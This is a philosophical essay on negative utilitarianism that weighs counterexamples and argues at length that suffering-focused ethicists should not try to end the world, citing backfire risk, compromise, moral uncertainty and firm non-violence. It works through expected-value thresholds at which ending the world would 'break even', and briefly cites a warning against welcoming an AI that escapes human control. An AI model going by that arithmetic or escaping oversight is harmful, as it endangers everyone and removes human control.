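Ajantaival also describes cases in which the rival theory recommends something that looks worse than a painless end. In "Intense Bliss with Hellish Cessation", the choice is between an everlasting world of contented people who feel neither suffering nor positive pleasure and a world of intense bliss that ends in a vast hell. Minimalists would choose the contented world. But if we score that world at 0, the bliss at 1,000,000 and the hell at −900,000, a classical utilitarian has to choose the world that ends in hell, because its total is 100,000. A weak negative utilitarian who counts suffering double would also choose it if the bliss exceeded 1,800,000.

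Classical utilitarians can object to the score of 0. Many people would call untroubled contentment good, and if it is even slightly good, everlasting contentment would outweigh any finite amount of bliss. Ajantaival could fix the case by making the contented world last only a finite time, since enough bliss would then make up for both the lost contentment and the hell.

Another of his cases involves no killing. A vast population is almost as blissful as possible, and adding a small group of people in extreme torment would lift everyone else to the maximum. If a billion people each gain 1 unit of well-being and the thousand people added each have a life at −100,000, the total gain is 1 billion units and the total loss is 100 million, so classical utilitarianism implies that we should add the tormented people.

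These cases show that classical utilitarianism has shocking implications. They are a weaker objection to a threshold view, on which both bargains would be unacceptable if the suffering were severe enough.

### Gustafsson's search for a one-sided counterexample

In a draft of *Against negative utilitarianism* dated 6 June 2022, Gustafsson accepts that many well-known counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that affect classical utilitarianism. He agrees that such counterexamples do little to decide between the two theories, and tries to find one without a counterpart.

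In Gustafsson's main case, "Bliss versus Torture", the same people live for the same length of time whichever outcome we choose, so nobody dies early. In outcome A, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain. Suppose the torture is as bad as 10 million pinpricks. If there are more than 10 million people, A contains more total suffering, so a strong negative utilitarian must choose B. Gustafsson objects that A seems better for everyone, including the person who would be tortured, and that it is more equal and contains less torture.

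Vinding responds in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. He points out that the case does not affect views on which torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, since they favor A. He then offers a counterpart for classical utilitarians, using "micro pains" and "micro pleasures" of equal intensity:

- In the first outcome, everyone has a neutral century followed by one micro pain.
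- In the second, one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has 50 years of micro pains and 50 years of micro pleasures, followed by two extra micro pleasures.

For a classical utilitarian, the 50 years of pains and the 50 years of pleasures cancel out, so everyone except the torture victim is 3 units better off in the second outcome. If the torture is again as bad as 10 million micro pains, the gains to about 3.3 million people are enough to justify it.

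Gustafsson anticipates this case in a footnote. He argues that if the pleasures are as intense as the pains, the second outcome is in most people's interest, and that anyone who disagrees is probably imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding replies that this assumes the disputed claim that a pleasure can cancel a pain. He adds that it ignores the worst feature of the case, that someone endures a century of torture so that others can have tiny pleasures.

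Vinding has a harsher version of the comparison. Instead of a neutral century, nearly everyone gets 50 years of torture and 50 years of equally intense pleasure, plus one micro pleasure, while one person is tortured for the whole century. With enough people, classical utilitarianism favors this over a world in which nobody suffers. Vinding thinks most people would much rather have the neutral life. He cites Tomasik's informal survey of 99 people, in which roughly 45 percent said they would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

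Gustafsson still seems to have found a real difference. By its own measure of well-being, classical utilitarianism can never favor an outcome that is worse for everyone in a fixed population, because that outcome would have a lower total. Vinding's cases look worse for everyone only if suffering counts for more within a life than equally intense pleasure. But Gustafsson also needs a premise about well-being. Vinding notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists would say the people in B who never feel pain are better off than the people in A. If they are right, A is better only for the torture victim. Whether the counterexample counts against only one of the theories therefore depends on whether happiness makes a life better, which is what the two theories disagree about.

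Gustafsson argues separately against lexical views that give severe pain absolute priority. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. The lexical view implies that the second outcome is better, however many people there are.

Vinding replies that a defender could place the line between mild discomfort and genuine pain, where a sharp break may seem more natural. He adds that classical utilitarians also have a sharp break, since they think a barely perceptible pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences. He also says, as Knutsson does in his reply to Ord, that the line need not be sharp, so Gustafsson's two nearly identical pains may not fall on opposite sides of it. But a blurred line doesn't help when the pains differ greatly in intensity.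 If a moment of extreme agony is worse than any amount of moderate pain, then a world where everyone has a century of moderate pain is better than one where everyone has a century of bliss and one person has a moment of extreme agony at the end.

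## Why would someone who wants to minimise suffering not try to end the world?

Unlike Smart's ruler, whose weapon could not fail, a real person who tried to end the world might not succeed. Several suffering-focused writers argue that an attempt would probably cause more suffering than it prevented. Ajantaival (2022) accepts that ending a world could be best in an imaginary case, but adds that people who want to minimise suffering have no special reason to aim for an empty world. A world full of people who never suffer would be just as good by their standard, and far more people would be willing to work towards it.

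### How an attempt could backfire

According to the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, a future in which nobody from Earth settles space is only slightly better by negative utilitarian standards than a decent future, in which the settlers give some weight to preventing suffering. A future that goes badly wrong would be vastly worse than either. The FAQ concludes that negative utilitarians should try to make the future safer rather than prevent it.

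Suppose an empty future contains 0 units of suffering, a decent future 10 and a terrible future 1,000. If the terrible future has a 5% chance and the decent one 95%, expected suffering (each amount multiplied by its probability, then added) is 50 + 9.5 = 59.5. Now suppose a failed attempt to end the world would raise the chance of the terrible future to 6%, because people would become more hostile to one another and less willing to listen to anyone who talks about suffering. Expected suffering after a failure would be 60 + 9.4 = 69.4. An attempt with a 1% chance of success would have expected suffering of 0.99 × 69.4, or about 68.7, which is worse than the 59.5 expected from doing nothing. The chance of success would have to exceed about 14% for the attempt to reduce expected suffering.

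The argument against trying to end the world depends on how likely the attempt is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. The gap between a decent future and a terrible one is not enough on its own, because ending the world would prevent the terrible future too. In the example, the terrible future accounts for 50 of the 59.5 units of suffering that success would prevent. If failure raised the chance of the terrible future only to 5.1%, the attempt would break even at a success rate of about 1.6%.

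These figures are invented, but any real attempt to end the world would almost certainly fail, and the same effort could go into something better. In the example, lowering the chance of the terrible future from 5% to 4% would reduce expected suffering to 49.6. An attempt to end the world would need about a 29% chance of success to reduce it as much.

The FAQ gives some reasons to expect that a failed attempt to end the world would make things worse. War or the collapse of civilisation might only delay space settlement, and the eventual settlers could have crueller values or take fewer precautions. The FAQ also warns against welcoming an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. A system with no concern for suffering might create sentient simulations or workers in pursuit of its goal, so a negative utilitarian would be naive to approve of one that filled space with paperclips just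 because paperclips can't suffer. The FAQ therefore argues that negative utilitarians have strong reasons to help make AI safe.

### Would success end suffering?

The example assumes that a successful attempt would reduce suffering to zero, and Knutsson lists several reasons to doubt this. If only humans died out, wild animals would have more room and nobody to help them, and he thinks most of them have bad lives. If all sentient life on Earth died out, it could evolve again. Our descendants might also reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or settle places that a crueller civilisation would otherwise take. If success would still leave 40 units of expected suffering, the attempt would need about a 34% chance of success to break even, rather than 14%. If success would leave more than 59.5 units, even an attempt certain to succeed would increase expected suffering.

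In a 1963 symposium on negative utilitarianism, the philosopher John Watkins argued that life might evolve again in a worse form, so someone who wanted to minimise pain would have to destroy the possibility of life, which is beyond human power. J. J. C. Smart replied in 1989 that the evolution of complex animals may have depended on many lucky accidents, which would make it unlikely to happen again. Even if it did, the Earth might first be free of pain for hundreds of millions of years. Smart also argued that negative utilitarians have a duty to reduce suffering only as far as they can.

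Smart's answer works against Watkins, who seems to treat incomplete success as failure. It is less effective against the worry about other civilisations, because they could cause more suffering than was prevented on Earth.

Some of the uncertainties favour extinction. If humanity died out, it could not take wild animals or something like factory farming to other planets, and Knutsson notes that another civilisation might not have time to evolve here before the Earth became uninhabitable. Ajantaival agrees that suffering spread across billions of planets would matter far more than suffering on this one. But he argues that we know too little about how common life is, or about how our descendants would compare with other settlers, to conclude that extinction would be better. He adds that a civilisation able and willing to end all suffering on Earth by ending life here could probably prevent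 more suffering by surviving and protecting beings elsewhere.

The FAQ suggests that shelters built to help a few people survive a catastrophe might be harmful on balance, because a rebuilt civilisation could have less humane values. Even so, it advises negative utilitarians to explain this risk to the builders rather than oppose them with hostility. The practical case therefore gives negative utilitarians a reason not to try to cause extinction, but it doesn't show that they should be glad that humanity survives.

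When the facts are this uncertain, someone is likely to misjudge them. The FAQ mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of many people can take a step alone, so the person who most overestimates its value takes it. If a hundred people could act, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would. This is one of the FAQ's reasons for a strong presumption against irreversible decisions.

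### Gains from compromise

Negative utilitarians share the world with people who want it to continue. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that groups with conflicting values can usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. Tomasik imagines a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. The two sides are equally strong, and the winner will control the future. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

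They could instead agree to let the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals. The welfarists would choose the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and would keep some of each kind. Tomasik suggests that each side might value this at about 60.

The terms of a deal depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik applies the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. In his example, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The weaker side still gets much less than the stronger one, but it gains more compared with fighting, which is encouraging for a small movement like suffering-focused ethics.

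Tomasik admits that compromise would not suit everyone. If the value of resources to someone rises with the square of the amount, half of everything is worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole, so they would prefer an even chance of getting it all. A person who cared only about ending suffering completely might likewise prefer a chance of extinction to a compromise. But minimising suffering doesn't require that attitude. As Ajantaival points out, the last step towards a world without suffering is worth no more than any other step that prevents as much suffering.

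One possible deal concerns space settlement. Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space, but he would accept other people's plans to do so and hopes they would take precautions against suffering in return. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), he asks would-be settlers to focus on making space settlement more humane rather than more likely.

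People with very different values could also work together to reduce s-risks, which are risks of far more suffering than there has been on Earth so far, because nearly everyone wants to avoid such outcomes. Ajantaival thinks that s-risks are probably the best focus for people who want to minimise suffering, because they are not extremely unlikely, could involve far more suffering than exists today, and receive little attention. He adds that many of the measures that would reduce them, such as better cooperation and wider moral concern, would also be useful in other ways. The agreement has limits, because a classical utilitarian might accept a small s-risk for a good chance of an enormous and happy civilisation, while a strong negative utilitarian would not.

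### Why should anyone trust a negative utilitarian?

Tomasik also explains why groups should help each other when they have not made a deal. In his example, two university clubs promote rival text editors, and each thinks the other's is harmful. Before a fair, each club can help organise the event or work only on its own stall. If both help, each scores 10, and if neither does, each scores 7.5. But if only one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each club does better by not helping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if neither does.

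When groups deal with each other repeatedly, one that refuses to help can expect the same treatment later, so cooperation tends to benefit each of them. Tomasik recommends helping other groups when it requires little sacrifice, not doing them great harm for a small gain, and withdrawing help from groups that don't return it. He also advises against cheating in secret, because being caught once could ruin a group's reputation.

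By these standards, trying to destroy the world would be disastrous. The FAQ describes it as close to the worst thing negative utilitarians could do from the point of view of other value systems, and says it would probably provoke strong hostility and make cooperation impossible. Vinding adds that most people already want to reduce suffering, so those who give it priority have many potential allies to lose. He thinks a single conflict can end cooperation, and recommends strict principles of non-aggression.

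But the prospect of future dealings can only deter someone who expects to fail, because nobody would be left to retaliate after a successful attempt. A ruler who was certain to succeed would have no need to compromise either. In a section of the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Caspar Oesterheld discusses a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on meeting again. In a very large universe, there may be many agents who reason as we do but have different values. If we respect other people's values, that is evidence that those agents will respect ours. Knutsson describes how someone could use this idea to argue against killing everyone, but the argument requires a disputed theory of rational choice and enough agents who think alike.

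Critics can also use the argument about cooperation against negative utilitarians. If negative utilitarians refrain from ending the world only because an attempt would fail and provoke hostility, everyone else has a reason to keep it that way. A strong negative utilitarian sees no value in a happy life for its own sake, even if the person living it desperately wants to continue, so other people might sensibly deter anyone with such views and keep them away from unaccountable power.

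The FAQ concedes that naive attempts to destroy the world are a real reason for concern if negative utilitarianism becomes more popular, and says that people should promote the theory only in a way that makes its cooperative side clear. Vinding cites psychological studies which found that people are less willing to trust consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, than people who stick to firm principles. This is also a problem for classical utilitarians, although they do value the happiness of the people who have to trust them.

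Assurances may not be enough, but negative utilitarians can also support laws and institutions that stop anyone, including themselves, from gaining the power to destroy the world. If they believe that trying to destroy it is likely to backfire, they should want these safeguards anyway.

### Doubts about the theory itself

Someone could be confident about all these facts and still be unsure whether negative utilitarianism is true. Suppose that ending the world scores +10 according to negative utilitarianism and −100 according to a rival theory that values future happiness. Someone with 70% confidence in negative utilitarianism and 30% in its rival could weight each score by their confidence in the theory. The result is 7 − 30 = −23, so they should leave the world alone. Above about 91% confidence in negative utilitarianism, the result becomes positive and favours ending the world. At 95%,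 for example, it is 9.5 − 5 = +4.5.

According to the FAQ, the rival theory's score might be so much larger because people who value happiness for its own sake could regard the loss of a vast and happy future as far worse than anything a negative utilitarian has to fear. Even a little confidence in their view could then be decisive. Tomasik adds that we would have had different values if we had grown up differently, and may still change our minds, so other people's convictions are some evidence of what we would believe after more thought. The FAQ also suggests that discoveries about the brain could change people's views about pleasure and suffering, and nobody could act on those new views if the world had ended.

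This reasoning needs a common scale for the two theories, and philosophers have no agreed way to construct one. The FAQ acknowledges that its conclusion depends on how we make the comparison. Multiplying all of negative utilitarianism's scores by 20 would not alter its ranking of any two outcomes, but the person with 70% confidence would then get 140 − 30 = +110. We could instead give the theories equal influence by rescaling their scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for each. But when the only options are to end the world or leave it alone, the theory that has more than half of our confidence would then always determine the choice, and 70% would be enough to justify ending the world.

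Lexical and threshold views make the problem worse. They hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, and one way to express this is to give such suffering an infinite negative score. Even with 1% confidence in the view, that score would outweigh every finite one, so a nearly convinced classical utilitarian would have to act like a threshold theorist. If an absolute duty not to kill also received an infinite score, the two scores would favour opposite choices and their sum would be undefined. Threshold theorists need not call such suffering "infinitely" worse, as Knutsson pointed out in his reply to Ord. But without infinite scores they would need another way to combine the theories, since they could no longer simply multiply and add.

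### Firm rules against violence

Many utilitarians think people get better results by following firm rules than by calculating the effects of each act. Vinding agrees. He thinks that minimising extreme suffering may be our highest moral aim in theory, but that we also need principles such as honesty and non-aggression to guide us in practice. People who follow these principles are easier to trust and cooperate with, and simple rules often lead to better decisions than elaborate calculations.

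Vinding also quotes Mayerfeld's warning about treating moral principles as rules of thumb. People who do this will break a principle whenever they calculate that it isn't needed to prevent suffering, and self-interest can distort the calculation even when they are sincere. A strong inhibition against breaking principles protects people from this bias. Vinding notes that such an inhibition may be even more important for political groups, whose members tend to favor their own side.

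Ajantaival proposes "pragmatically absolute" non-violence. He thinks people should make non-violence part of their character and not look for exceptions, because this leads to less suffering. He considers the erosion of norms against violence a major risk factor for s-risks. His example is a small group that tries to shut down factory farms by force. Even if closing the farms would be right, the group would probably fail, turn more powerful people against its cause and perhaps make the world more ruthless. He also quotes David Pearce, who calls himself nearly a pacifist but allows that violence may be unavoidable in exceptional circumstances. That exception shows how a rule justified by its effects differs from the basic duty not to kill that some pluralists accept.

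Suppose people who decide to break the rule are right one time in ten, preventing 100 units of suffering, and wrong the other nine times, causing 50 units each time. On average, each decision to break the rule adds 35 units of suffering (45 − 10), so everyone should follow it, even though breaking it would lead to less suffering one time in ten.

Knutsson gives three reasons for thinking that such dispositions do not answer the world-exploder objection, and the first relies on this distinction. A negative utilitarian with an excellent character might be unable to kill everyone, but the theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if it led to the least suffering. Smart's objection was about what the theory implies, so advice about character doesn't answer it.

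Knutsson's second reason is that the best dispositions vary from person to person. If killing everyone would be right in some situation, it might be best for at least one person, such as a president or dictator, to be prepared to do it. One could reply that nobody can identify that person in advance, and that leaders who believe they are the exception are especially dangerous. This reply supports a strict rule against killing everyone for every real leader, but it doesn't rule out that one of them ought to have had a different disposition.

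His third reason applies to utilitarians who recommend firm rules but also want some people to calculate in particular cases. If they allow exceptions, a decision about the whole world seems important enough to qualify. Vinding and Mayerfeld could answer that high stakes also make biased calculations more harmful. This reply is persuasive when the calculation is uncertain, as it would be in any real case, but Smart's ruler faces no uncertainty. Knutsson adds that classical utilitarians face the same difficulty if they appeal to good character to explain why they would not kill everyone and replace them with happier beings.
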